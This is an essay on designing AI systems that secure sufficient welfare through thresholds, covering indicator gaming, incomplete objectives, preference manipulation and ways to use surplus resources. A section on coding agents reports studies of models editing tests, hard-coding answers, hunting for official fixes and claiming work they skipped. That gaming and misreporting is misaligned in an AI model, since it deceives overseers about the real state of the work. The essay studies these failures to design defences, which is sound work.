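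People can still benefit from a threshold when many cases only just meet it. Since 2004, English public hospitals have had to admit, discharge or transfer nearly all emergency patients (98% at first, 95% from 2010) within four hours of arrival. In 2011/12, a hospital that missed the target in a given week paid about $300 for each patient over the limit, compared with the average of $140 it received for treating a patient. The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* reports that more than 10% of patients left in the ten minutes before the limit.

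Some of this was probably gaming. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) found that the target led hospitals to admit more patients to wards, and that the extra admissions involved little further treatment, which suggests that staff were admitting patients to meet the target. But for the patients the target affected, waits also fell by 21 minutes, deaths within 30 days by 14%, and deaths within a year by 3%. The Institute for Fiscal Studies estimates that the target led to around 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13, at a cost the health service would normally accept.

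The target applied to every hospital at once, so Gruber and colleagues had no untreated group for comparison. They instead estimated how waits would have looked without the spike, assuming that the patients whom staff hurried through were otherwise like the rest. The patients' recorded characteristics support this assumption, but the estimate would be off if staff had chosen them for reasons that don't appear in the records. The drop in deaths varied with how ill patients were, as did the cut in waiting, but it varied little with ward crowding, which affected admissions but hardly changed waits. This is fairly persuasive evidence that faster care saved the lives and that the extra admissions mostly added cost. A separate study of more than five million English patients, reported in Scimex's *When emergency department wait times exceed 5 hours, more people die*, likewise linked delays of six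 to eight hours to one extra death for every 82 patients.

Officials in the two countries may have been equally eager to look good, but they had different ways of doing it. A Colombian official could lower a family's score at a desk without meeting the family. An English hospital could stop the clock with a pointless admission, but someone still had to attend to the patient first, and the patient benefited from getting that attention sooner. A designer should look for indicators like the English one, which are hard to improve without also improving the good they measure.

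### Coding agents that pass the tests

The best evidence on whether AI systems fake their indicators comes from programming. Coding agents, which are AI models that write and run software, usually work with automated tests that check whether a program gives the right outputs. The tests are an indicator of working software, and passing them is the threshold.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built tasks that an honest agent can't pass. They altered a test in each of a set of existing programming problems to contradict the written instructions, and told the agents to put the instructions first, so an agent could pass only by cheating. GPT-5, the strongest model they tried, cheated on 76% of one set of tasks from real software projects, but on only 2.9% of a set of self-contained problems. Some models edited the tests after being told not to. In one case GPT-5 wrote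 an object that counted as equal to any text a test compared it with.

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) found that most of the gap between passing tests and working software arises without such tricks. They gave agents 30 larger projects, the biggest being an operating system. Visible tests checked each feature separately, and hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did much worse on the hidden ones. The gap in the worst tenth of runs grew by about 27 percentage points with each tenfold increase in project size.

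One agent had to build a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. It wrote a real compiler that scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the hidden ones. Later in the same run, it wrote a version that looked up the answers to the visible tests in a 2,900-line table, which scored 97% on the visible tests and 0% on the hidden ones. The search program choosing between versions involved no deceit; it compared the two visible scores and dropped the real compiler because its score was lower.

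Deliberate exploits were rare, however. More often, an agent wrote features that worked separately but not together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. A welfare system could fail in the same way. Surveys might show that Irena, the night cleaner from the earlier example, has enough health, enough friends and enough free time, even though her week is arranged so that she is never free when her friends are awake.

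Newer models seem to cheat less. *Reward Hacking*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model, gives cheating rates on impossible coding problems of 37.5% for that model and 45% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. When the models were told not to cheat, the rates were 20% and 37.5%, respectively. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, December 2026) reports that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

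The problem hasn't gone away, though. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested models on hard, unseen problems in an environment where they couldn't get at the answer. Nearly all of the models tried to find it anyway, for example by searching the project's history for the official fix. Severe cases are less common in everyday work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of 8,600 real sessions. Less visible failures are much more frequent when the job is long and dull. *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do* (NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 agents to review collections of files. The agents left some files unopened in two-thirds of runs, and in about four out of five of those runs they didn't tell the user.

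It is uncertain how much of this carries over to welfare. A coding agent can run a test in seconds and try again many times, while a health survey takes months, so an AI optimizing welfare would have fewer chances to find a trick by trial and error. But programmers can write hidden tests because they know what a correct program does, and nobody has a comparable specification for friendship. Judging welfare is probably closer to marking an essay. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) examined AI-written marking criteria for tasks that have no honest, decisive answer. On a selected set of 45 hard tasks, answers designed to exploit the criteria succeeded at least 36% of the time, whichever model had written the criteria. For one model's criteria, however, the measured rate ranged from 33% to 76% depending only on how the researchers verified the results. The problem seems likely to arise in welfare too,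 but these percentages are weak evidence of how common it would be.

### Making honesty the cheaper option

A safety margin gives little protection against faked results. An official who can write a score of 47 can write 31 just as easily, and the compiler with the lookup table would have met any pass mark up to 97%.

Using several indicators for each good works better if each one takes a separate trick to fake. Suppose it takes 20 units of resources to find Irena real friends, and 4 units to fake any one indicator of friendship. With a single indicator, the optimizer fakes it. With six, faking them all takes 24 units, so the optimizer finds her real friends. But if one trick can fake every indicator, adding more doesn't help. The Colombian score drew on about 24 questions, and this didn't prevent forgery, because each municipality processed all the answers itself. Most of the forgers seem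 to have altered the answers and let the formula produce the score they wanted.

Zhao and colleagues tested a version of this defence by letting agents see tests of combined features. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on a database task, rose by 25 on the compiler, and barely changed on several other tasks. They suggest that richer tests help when an agent can do the work but lacks a signal, and can backfire when the work is too hard for it.

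False measurements are a particular danger when a system has hard constraints. If the thresholds can't actually be met, a hard constraint rules out every honest plan and leaves only plans that produce false readings. The system therefore needs a way to report failure. When Zhong and colleagues let agents stop and flag a task for a human, GPT-5's cheating rate on one set of tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and that of OpenAI's o3 fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. A rule for ranking plans that fall short serves a similar purpose for welfare thresholds, because it lets the system choose the best of those plans instead of faking success.

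Independent audits check a random sample of people with measurements that the optimizer neither sees nor controls. They are good at detecting widespread fakery. If 5% of records are false, a random sample of 100 will include at least one false record 99% of the time, and auditors who miss half of the fakes will still catch at least one 92% of the time. Hiding the tests from agents in *ImpossibleBench* brought cheating close to zero, but it also made the agents worse at ordinary tasks because they could no longer check their work against the tests. It therefore seems best to keep some indicators visible and others secret.

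Auditors also have to be able to recognize faked results. Zhong and colleagues had AI models review transcripts of successful cheating. The reviewers caught 86–89% of cases on self-contained problems but only 42–65% on larger projects, and sometimes accepted a plausible excuse for ignoring the instructions. Local scrutiny seems to have helped a little in Colombia, where the jump at 47 was slightly smaller in places with more community organizations or newspaper readers. The government introduced a new questionnaire in 2003 and kept its formula secret, but Camacho and Conover cite later evidence that individuals manipulated the new system too.

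An audit stays independent only if nobody uses its results to train the system or to choose between versions of it. Otherwise it becomes another visible test. Catching a cheat may also not be enough if other AI agents can see how it worked. In experiments with about 20,000 agents, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) found that most agents copied a teammate's cheat even when it was labeled "rejected".

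### Goods that nobody listed

Auditing the thresholds on a list can't protect a welfare good that the list omits. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes what an optimizer does to things its instructions leave out. In the paper's model, people care about L features of the world, and more of any feature is better. Each feature has a lowest possible level and uses some of a limited stock of resources. People give a robot an objective that covers only J of these features (J < L), and the robot keeps changing the world to score higher on that objective.

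By their Theorem 1, if the robot eventually settles on one state of the world, every feature missing from its objective is at its lowest possible level in that state. If a missing feature were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a feature in the objective. Its score would go up, so it can't have settled yet.

In this model, a threshold is a minimum that the designers have raised. If the objective is pleasure and health has a threshold of 20, the theorem implies that health will end up at 20, the lowest level the robot is allowed to reach. If autonomy has no threshold, it will end up as low as it can physically go. The same proof therefore explains why people get only the minimum of the goods with thresholds and lose the others.

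The table uses the earlier example with 100 units to show what happens when the designers forget autonomy. It gives the person's true welfare calculated in two ways, by adding the square roots of the four levels and by multiplying the levels themselves.

| Thresholds | Pleasure, health, relationships, autonomy | Sum of square roots | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 for health, relationships and autonomy | 40, 20, 20, 20 | 19.7 | 320,000 |
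| 20 for health and relationships | 60, 20, 20, 0 | 16.7 | 0 |
| None | 100, 0, 0, 0 | 10.0 | 0 |

If welfare is the sum of its goods, a list of thresholds that omits autonomy is still much better than no list. If welfare is their product, meeting the two remaining thresholds does nothing for a person without autonomy, who has no welfare whatever else they have. Welfare is presumably somewhere between a sum and a product, and closer to a product for some goods than for others.

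The loss can also be unlimited. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimizing an incomplete objective eventually pushes welfare below any given level if two conditions hold. First, for every level of welfare, the achievable states that are at least that good must form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or terrible. Second, some feature missing from the objective must have a low enough minimum. The first condition holds, for instance, when total welfare and total resource use are each sums over the features, raising any feature by one unit always takes at least some fixed positive amount of resources, and the extra welfare from putting more resources into any one feature shrinks toward zero.

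For example, suppose autonomy can fall below zero, because people can suffer coercion as well as lack choices. Each point below zero frees one unit for pleasure and subtracts one point of welfare. Suppose also that each of the other three goods adds the square root of its amount to welfare. When autonomy is at −100, the person has 160 points of pleasure and a total welfare of −78. At −1,000, the total is −958. Each extra unit of pleasure adds less welfare than the last, while each further point of coercion subtracts the same amount. Thresholds for health and relationships don't prevent this. The proof requires only one missing feature that can fall far enough, wherever the minimums for the other features are.

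Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a company that ranks posts for its users and cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content variety and community well-being. The company can put only two of these into its objective. Whichever two it picks, the overall result improves at first but eventually becomes worse than at the start.

This is a serious problem for the proposal, but it is overstated in the model in one respect, because the model assumes that every feature competes for resources. If close friendships bring a sense of belonging with them, a threshold for friendship also protects belonging, even if belonging isn't on the list. The dangerous omissions are goods that use something the AI could use for its objective, and that nothing on the list depends on. Privacy might be one, since a system that watches people closely can probably secure their health with fewer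 resources. Checking each candidate good against these two conditions is more practical than trying to write a complete list.

### Revising the list in time

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies. One is to make the robot hold every missing feature at its current level, which guarantees that any gain in the objective is a real gain. This remedy resembles the rule that protected the woman with 25 points of everything. It is hard to apply because the robot would have to avoid affecting things nobody has told it about.

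The other remedy is for people to revise the objective at regular intervals. This fails against a robot that behaves as badly as possible, because between revisions it could destroy a vast amount of something unlisted for a tiny gain in its score. The safest policy would be to switch it off at once and gain nothing. So Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the robot is efficient, meaning it gives up an unlisted feature only to use the freed resources for a listed one. They prove that people can then guarantee an improvement by choosing the J features that currently add the most welfare per unit of resources. The guarantee covers only small changes from the current state, so people have to choose again as the world changes.

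At (60, 20, 20, 0), for instance, one more unit of resources would add 0.06 to true welfare if spent on pleasure, 0.11 if spent on health or relationships, and 1 if spent on autonomy. A reviewer should therefore add autonomy to the list next. This method is attractive because it doesn't require a complete theory of welfare. People only need to know what they are most short of now, and they often do.

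The timing of reviews matters a lot. Suppose the optimizer starts with (25, 25, 25, 25) and moves 5 units a month from autonomy to pleasure. If the designers review it after one month, they find (30, 25, 25, 20) and a welfare of 19.9, and they add a threshold of 20 for autonomy. If they wait five months, autonomy is already gone. The proof therefore requires a limit on how fast the robot changes the world between reviews. The British groups who draw up a minimum household budget start again every four years, which works because the country's needs change slowly. A capable AI system could change far more in four years than a housing market does, so the designers would have to slow it down or review it much more often.

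People must also still be able to revise the list, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the robot must not hinder them. That makes it especially bad to leave autonomy off, because someone who has lost it may be unable to complain or to get anyone to act on the complaint. I would give autonomy a threshold from the start, even in a design that leaves many other goods for later.

### Changing people so that they have enough

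A system can also meet a threshold by changing people's attitudes instead of their circumstances. Suppose Irena, who says she is content, starts to miss having friends. Rearranging her hours so that she can meet people would take 20 units of resources, while skilfully persuading her over a few weeks that friendship is overrated would take 2. If the threshold is contentment, both plans meet it, and the optimizer chooses persuasion.

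This counts as gaming if the design treats contentment only as an indicator of friendship, because the system has then tampered with the measurement. But if contentment is the good itself, as a reader of Frankfurt might suppose, Irena has enough by the designers' own definition. No audit would find anything wrong, since the records are accurate and she would confirm them if asked.

Setting the threshold on what people are able to have doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose the designers require that 80% of the people who want close friends be able to make some. In Irena's town, 100 people want close friends, but there are only enough clubs and free evenings for 40 of them to succeed. The system could meet the threshold by doubling the opportunities. It could also meet it without anyone gaining a friend, by persuading 50 of the 60 people who would have failed to stop wanting friends. Then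 40 of the remaining 50 would succeed, which is 80%.

The designers could judge each person's situation by the wants they had before the system acted. This blocks the persuasion, but it also ignores changes that people are right to welcome, such as when a teenager learns to love mathematics at school or a depressed man begins to want company again after treatment. A better test is whether the person would have agreed to the change if someone had explained it in advance, including why the system was proposing it. The depressed man probably would have agreed, but Irena probably wouldn't agree to become indifferent to friendship so that the system can save 18 units. The test is far from perfect because a persuasive system could also influence whether people agree, so someone independent of the system should ask them.

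A measurement that doesn't depend on what people want, such as the hours Irena spends with friends, helps here as it does when people adapt to hardship. But a large change in what people want should prompt an investigation even if every indicator looks fine. Thresholds restrict only outcomes, so designers who object to a method, such as deliberately lowering people's hopes, have to prohibit it separately.

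One crude way to meet every threshold is to change who is in the population. Everyone in a town may have enough only because its sickest residents have died or moved away. The designers should therefore decide whom the thresholds cover before the system starts, keep measuring people who leave, and count an avoidable early death as a level of zero for every good.

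## What should be pursued once every threshold is met?

Thresholds rule out some plans, but they don't determine which of the remaining plans a system should carry out. In the earlier example, an optimizer has 100 units to divide among one person's pleasure, health, relationships and autonomy, and must provide at least 20 of each of the last three, which takes 60 units. Counting only whole units, there are 135,751 ways to use or save the other 40, all of which meet every threshold. If the designers don't specify how to choose, the choice will depend on an arbitrary detail of the program, such as which plan the search happened to find first.

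Once every threshold is met, the optimizer pursues its residual objective. If it leaves the 40 units unused, the person's true welfare (the sum of the square roots of the four levels) is 13.4. Putting them all into pleasure raises welfare to 19.7, and the best use of them raises it to 20. Even the worst way of using all 40, putting them into a single good that already has 20, gives 16.7. So in this example, using the surplus at all matters more than using it well, provided that the designers are roughly right about what makes life go well.

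### Stopping at enough

Frankfurt held that once everyone has enough, it doesn't matter who has more. Someone can agree with that and still think it good for people to have more. Crisp (2003), in *Equality, Priority, and Compassion*, sets his threshold at the point where compassion ends, but he doesn't recommend stopping there. In a passage quoted in Benbaji's (2006) *Sufficiency or Priority?*, he calls utilitarianism "one plausible view" of what to do above the threshold, and adds that his argument from compassion doesn't settle the matter.

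The best reason to stop at the thresholds is distrust of the objective. Designers who add thresholds as a safeguard already suspect that the objective is wrong, and a system that stops there never acts on the objective. But people then miss out on everything else the system could have done for them. In the example, the person gets no pleasure because pleasure had no threshold. Giving pleasure a threshold of 20 as well would raise welfare to 17.9 and still leave 20 units unused, so designers who want the system to stop should set generous thresholds for every good they can think of.

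A system also can't stop once every threshold is met, because people age and friends move away, so it has to keep working to prevent anyone from falling below the thresholds. With no other goal, it would use its spare resources to make shortfalls ever less likely, which is the endless pursuit of certainty described earlier.

### Adding up the gains

The system could instead maximize total welfare among people who have enough. The best-known argument for this is Crisp's Beverly Hills case, in which some fine wine can go either to 10 rich people or to 10,000 super-rich people, and each recipient would gain two units of welfare. One form of prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the worse off, favours the 10. Crisp finds this absurd and concludes that above a certain level the worse off have no special claim.

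Benbaji (2005), in *The Doctrine of Sufficiency*, argues that Warren Buffett being less well off than Bill Gates is no reason to benefit Buffett first. He thinks that when people are on the same side of a threshold, we should do whatever produces the most welfare.

Benbaji also considers an objection involving two people, Smith and Jones, who have had equally long and happy lives and will both die without treatment. A doctor can give one of them ten more happy years or both of them five. The totals are equal, but giving one person all ten years seems unfair. Benbaji replies that anyone who needs a life-saving drug is badly off now, however good their life has been. If he is right, an AI system should apply its thresholds to people's present condition as well as to their lives as a whole, because otherwise it could treat a dying man as someone who already has enough.

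Casal objects that large inequalities still seem unfair when everyone has enough. Some people are born into families with money and contacts, for example, "while others inherit little more than a name". A system that maximizes the total would add to such inequalities whenever the better-off gain more from each unit of resources. Suppose Nora is at 55 points and Omar at 90, with a threshold of 50. If a unit gives Nora one point and Omar two, the system gives Omar the entire surplus.

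Knight thinks the Beverly Hills case is misleading because its name makes people think of money, and two very rich people may be about equally happy. It also makes them think of our own world, where neither group seems to deserve more wine while others live in extreme poverty. Knight replaces it with a world of only two people, one at 999 points and the other at 1,000, and thinks there is slightly more reason to help the one at 999. The reason seems stronger if she is a point behind only because someone, now dead, discriminated against her.

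Hickey (2023), in *Sufficiency, Limits, and Multi-Threshold Views*, offers another explanation of Crisp's intuition. Philosophers commonly hold that principles of justice apply only when resources are moderately scarce, and a world whose main problem is how to distribute fine wine doesn't meet that condition. People may therefore feel that nothing is at stake, whichever theory of justice is correct. Cholewa, in *Sufficient Level and Beverly Hills*, examines three more specific versions of the case and proposes two thresholds instead of one.

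These replies weaken the case for ignoring distribution, but none of them shows how much priority Nora should have. They also don't affect the argument for using the surplus, since Crisp and Knight agree that somebody should get the wine.

### The shift thesis

Shields's shift thesis allows the system to favour the worse-off above the threshold, but less strongly than below it. The marginal weight of our reasons to help someone is how much one more point for that person matters, and it normally falls as the person becomes better off. According to the thesis, the rate at which it falls changes abruptly at the threshold, though the weight itself doesn't have to jump.

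Suppose the threshold is 50, and one more point has a weight of 4 for someone at 0. The weight falls by 0.04 with each point up to 50, and by 0.01 with each point after that. If the system must choose between giving ten points to someone at 40 and fewer points to someone at 5, it favors the person at 5 when they would gain at least six. Nora and Omar are also 35 points apart, but both are above the threshold. If Omar would gain ten points, the system favors Nora only if she would gain at least nine. If the weight stopped falling at 50, the system would add up gains above the threshold without favoring anyone, the view Crisp finds plausible.

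This answers Casal's complaint, because Nora's lower position always counts for something. It also avoids the worst of the cliff effects, because the weight doesn't jump. But Shields's claim is about the shape of the line, so a designer still has to choose the numbers. If the weight fell by only 0.001 per point above the threshold, the AI would treat Nora and Omar almost alike.

It is also unclear why there should be exactly one shift in how benefits are weighted. Huseby (2017) reports, and finds plausible, Gustaf Arrhenius's suggestion that prioritarianism consists of many small shifts, which would make Shields's theory, with only one, a minimal form of prioritarianism. If Arrhenius is right, designers who already have hard constraints could use an ordinary prioritarian objective once those constraints are met. The weight on benefits would fall smoothly as welfare rises, so the designers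 would have no further thresholds to defend.

### More thresholds higher up

Benbaji prefers further thresholds to a gradually falling weight. On his multi-level view, a benefit matters more when its recipients are below more thresholds, when more people receive it, and when it is larger.

The lowest of Benbaji's three thresholds marks personhood. Suppose someone who falls below a welfare level of −30 loses the mental capacities that make them a person. Treatment could either keep one patient from falling to −31 or raise another from −25 to −20. Benbaji thinks most people would treat the first patient, although the second would gain five times as much. He thinks this priority would disappear if the first patient were in no danger of crossing the threshold.

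The next threshold is the line between being in pain and not being in pain, and it applies to particular moments of a life. If a pill could either spare one person a mildly painful hour or give someone else great pleasure, it should go to the person who would be in pain.

The highest threshold is the luxury threshold, above which small benefits bring only things like another holiday or better wine. It is the most relevant one for a system that has already met its basic thresholds. Suppose it is set at 90, and a point counts double for anyone below it. The system can give Nora, who is at 55, three points or give Omar five. If Omar is at 92, Nora's gain counts as 6 and his as 5, so the system helps her. If he is at 84, his gain counts as 10, so the system helps him. The value of a point still drops abruptly at the threshold, but the drop is limited, so a large enough benefit to someone above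 it can outweigh a small benefit to someone below.

Timmer (2022), in *Weighted sufficientarianisms*, uses a low threshold for basic needs and a high one for a very good life. Benefits below the low threshold have absolute priority over benefits above the high one. Between neighbouring ranges the priority is weaker, and large enough benefits to enough people can overcome it. This keeps a tiny need from outweighing a huge gain to people who have only just enough. Timmer later applied the same kind of view to duties to future generations in *Intergenerational justice and freedom from deprivation*.

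However, an optimizer that applied these priorities directly could have circular preferences. Suppose plan A gives one person the last point needed to meet basic needs, plan B brings a million people from a modest life to a very good one, and plan C gives large gains to billions who already have very good lives. B can then outweigh A, and C can outweigh B, but A has absolute priority over C, so whichever plan the system chooses, it prefers another. The AI proposal avoids this by giving the basic thresholds absolute priority over everything above them, but this leads to the harsh results that Knight describes.

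All these views use a single scale of welfare, while the AI proposal has several goods. Nielsen combines the two in what he calls the umbel view. Basic needs have absolute priority. Above them are separate groups of goods, with their own thresholds and no common measure, and the view doesn't rank the groups. Inequality stops mattering only when nobody is below any threshold. The lack of a ranking may match how people experience these goods, but it leaves an optimizer with nothing to maximize, so it still needs another way to choose between them.

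### Upper limits

Hickey argues that anyone who sets a minimum has good reason to set a maximum too. The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns coined the name limitarianism for the view that people can have too much. In Hickey's combined view, people have a right to enough to reach the lower threshold, may keep what they have between the two thresholds, and have a duty to give up anything above the upper one.

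Minimums by themselves limit how much anyone can have when resources are finite. In Hickey's example, ten people share 30 units and each has a right to at least two. Nobody can have more than 12, because the other nine must have at least 18 between them. In the same way, thresholds of 20 for each of three other goods limited pleasure to 40 in the 100-unit example.

There are two main arguments for a stricter limit. The first, that money beyond the limit could meet other people's urgent needs with little loss to the rich, no longer applies once everyone has enough of every good. The second is that very rich people can turn wealth into political power through lobbying, campaign spending and control of the media. This argument still applies when nobody is poor. However, if political standing has its own threshold and meeting it requires roughly equal influence, a cap on wealth is just one way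 to keep everyone above that threshold.

Critics object that any cap is arbitrary. Hickey replies that someone who already defends one threshold can hardly object to the idea of another. The more serious problem for an optimizer is waste. If pleasure is capped at 30 and nothing else is in the objective, the system stops at (30, 20, 20, 20) and leaves ten units unused, so welfare is 18.9 instead of 19.7. The cap does give some protection against a plan like mass sedation, because pleasure above it no longer raises the score. But a cap only removes options, and the system still needs a way to choose among those that remain.

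### What groups choose when nobody knows their place

From the 1980s, Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer ran experiments on which rule people would choose for distributing income. Small groups of students discussed the options before anyone knew what income they would get. This imitated John Rawls's original position, in which people choose principles of justice without knowing their own place in society. The students compared four rules:

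- make the lowest income as high as possible, which is close to what Rawls thought people would choose
- make the average income as high as possible
- make the average as high as possible while guaranteeing everyone a minimum
- make the average as high as possible while limiting the gap between the highest and lowest incomes

A group had to agree unanimously to adopt a rule, and its choice affected what its members were paid. Most groups chose the highest average with a guaranteed minimum, and hardly any chose Rawls's rule. This was true in both the United States and Canada, and Grzegorz Lissowski, Tadeusz Tyszka and Włodzimierz Okrasa found broadly the same preference among Polish students.

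The favourite rule, like the AI proposal, sets a minimum for everyone and then maximizes. The results are also some evidence against upper limits, since groups could choose a rule that limited the gap and few wanted it. But the participants were students playing for modest sums, so they had little reason to worry about great wealth buying political power.

A finding about income is weaker evidence about a list of welfare goods. People can spend income on whatever they lack, so a rule that raises average income leaves most of the trade-offs between goods to them. A system that maximizes pleasure above a minimum of health makes those trade-offs itself. Income is also easy to measure, and the students knew exactly what they were maximizing, so they never had to consider that a higher average might be a sign of something like sedation. The experiments therefore support guaranteeing a minimum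 and then using the surplus for people's benefit, but they don't support any particular measure of that benefit.

### Leaving the surplus to people

The system could divide the surplus into shares and let people decide what to do with them. This suits Nielsen's view that the goods have no ranking above basic needs. If 40 units of friendship are neither better nor worse in general than 40 units of knowledge, a person's preference for friendship settles which to pursue in her own life. Letting people choose also uses information the system may lack, such as how much she enjoys her cousins' company.

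Under the square-root formula, a person who spends all 40 units on herself has a welfare between 16.7 and 20. Splitting them equally among the four goods gives 19.6. Someone who puts everything into music lessons might score badly, but the formula could be wrong about her welfare.

The main difficulty is that many benefits, such as clean air, parks and medical research, don't come in personal shares. People have to decide on these together, so the designers also need a voting rule. Setting the size of the shares reopens the earlier dispute about distribution. Equal shares would leave Omar as far ahead of Nora as before, and Knight would want the shares to reflect people's responsibility for their own situation. Finally, the system can limit how freely people choose. If it has spent months persuading them that they want whatever is easiest to provide, the surplus will go to that.

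### Aiming for a region

Dima and colleagues avoid maximization altogether. Designers pick several quantities to track, called evaluation metrics, and each action adds to or subtracts from a running total for each one. They then describe an aspiration set, all the combinations of expected totals that they would accept. For example, someone might ask for ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most €1 each. The system could then buy seven apples and three oranges for €9 or three apples and seven oranges for €10, with no reason to choose one over the other.

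The aspiration set must be convex, meaning that any mixture of two acceptable combinations is also acceptable. It must also be bounded, so designers who set minimums have to set a maximum for each metric as well, even if it is only the most the system could achieve.

The system's task is to turn this overall target into a series of smaller ones. It starts by working backwards from the end to estimate which expected totals it could still reach from each situation. At each step it then does the following:

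1. It gives each action it is considering a target that the action can reach. It also gives each action a probability, so that the targets average out to something inside the current one.
2. It picks an action at random using those probabilities, carries it out and sees what happens.
3. It sets a new target for the time remaining. Across everything that might have happened, what the system has gained plus the new target must average out to something inside the action's target.

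Suppose an elderly man wants 20 to 24 hours of company over the next two months. The system could sign him up for a choir, which would give him an expected 26 to 30 hours depending on what else it arranges, or book home visits, which would give him 10 to 18. Neither option alone would give him the amount he wants. The system therefore sets a target of 26 to 30 hours for the choir and 14 to 18 for the visits, then tosses a fair coin to choose between them, which gives him 20 to 24 hours on average.

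Now suppose the coin picks the choir. In the first month, he spends 20 hours with the other singers if they get on and 8 if they don't, and the two are equally likely. Either way, the system arranges another 12 to 16 hours in the second month. His total is 32 to 36 hours if they get on and 20 to 24 if they don't. So he gets the amount he asked for only if the coin picks the choir and he doesn't get on with the singers.

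The method's main weakness for welfare thresholds is that it guarantees only expected totals. Dima and colleagues prove that these will be inside the aspiration set if the set is achievable and the system's model of the world is correct, but the actual totals may be far outside it. Designers can partly fix this by choosing different metrics. If a metric is 1 when an event happens and 0 when it doesn't, its expected total is the probability of that event. The aspiration set could then require at least a 99% chance that the man gets 20 hours of company. With many people, it could also allow at most a 0.1% chance that they all fall short together, whether or not their shortfalls are independent.

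Calculating everything the system could achieve is hard, so the method uses a simpler shape with one more corner than there are metrics. Each corner is the result of a complete plan. With two metrics, the shape is a triangle whose corners are the results of three plans, and the system can reach any point inside it by mixing those plans.

### Using the freedom that is left

A system that only has to stay inside a region usually has many acceptable actions. Dima and colleagues let it choose one candidate freely from all the available actions, and choose others that can correct its course. It then gives the freely chosen action the highest probability the target allows. Smaller targets for the individual actions allow a wider range of probabilities. If the targets in the example were 26 to 28 hours for the choir and 16 to 18 for the visits, the choir could have any probability from 40% to 60%,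 and the overall average would still be acceptable.

The designers can use this freedom to make the system cautious. One criterion, disordering potential, measures how unpredictable the system could make the future if it malfunctioned or tried to cause disorder. In a world without chance, this is the logarithm of the number of different futures the system could bring about. A system that controls the power grid could bring about far more futures than one that can only book home visits, so the criterion discourages the system from gaining that kind of control. Another criterion compares the system's behaviour with a default, such as what people usually do in the same situation, and penalises actions people rarely take. The system can also favour actions that make the totals less variable, which would help the man with the choir.

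Dima and colleagues advise against minimizing any of these measures, since that would be another form of extreme optimization. They suggest adding the measures into a single score and choosing an action at random, with lower-scoring actions more likely. With one setting of their formula, three actions scoring 0, 1 and 2 would be chosen with probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. They also think randomness itself provides some safety, because a random action is "very unlikely to be special in a harmful way".

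This is the most developed version of choosing the least drastic acceptable plan, and it fits the reason for having thresholds better than maximizing pleasure does. But a measure of how drastic a plan is can also be wrong. If most people ignore their lonely neighbours, a system that stays close to what people usually do will tend to ignore them too, at least once they have the minimum of company.

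The method is also far from practical for whole populations. It assumes a finite world in which the system knows the probabilities and no situation recurs. The published simulations of finding the corner plans used at most eight metrics. In the simplest case, Dima and colleagues' bound on the time needed to choose an action grows with the fourth power of the number of metrics. Going from five metrics to 5,000, enough for a thousand people with five goods each, would multiply that bound by a trillion.

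### If the system is wrong about welfare

The 100-unit example has so far assumed that measured pleasure is good for people. The table compares ways of using the 40 spare units when that is true, when measured pleasure is worthless, and when each unit of it subtracts 0.1 from welfare, as pleasure from an addictive drug might. The other three goods count as before.

| Use of the 40 units | Pleasure, health, relationships, autonomy | Pleasure is good | Worthless | Harmful |
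|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them unused | 0, 20, 20, 20 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 13.4 |
| Spend all on pleasure | 40, 20, 20, 20 | 19.7 | 13.4 | 9.4 |
| Cap pleasure at 20, leave the rest | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 17.9 | 13.4 | 11.4 |
| Raise the lowest good first | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 20.0 | 15.0 | 12.5 |
| Split equally among the four | 10, 30, 30, 30 | 19.6 | 16.4 | 15.4 |
| Divide at random (average result) | varies | 19.2 | 16.3 | 15.3 |

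Spending everything on pleasure is nearly the best option in one case and the worst in another. If pleasure is harmful, the plan that would be ideal if it were good does worse than leaving the units unused. An equal split loses only 0.4 points in the favourable case and beats leaving the units unused in all three cases. Random division does almost as well, which gives some support to Dima and colleagues' preference for it. Both methods work because they spread the surplus over several goods, so a mistake about one good affects only part of the surplus.

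Spreading the surplus helps less if the mistake is leaving a good off the list. Using resources at all might reduce people's privacy or damage a landscape they love. In this example, spending all 40 units in the ideal way is worse than spending none if each unit removes more than about 0.16 points of some unlisted good. The system can also spend only part of the surplus. The first nine units spent on pleasure raise welfare from 13.4 to 16.4 if pleasure is good, which is nearly half of the possible gain for less than a quarter of the surplus. A cautious designer could have the system use the surplus in small amounts, spread over several goods, and let people check the results before it uses more.
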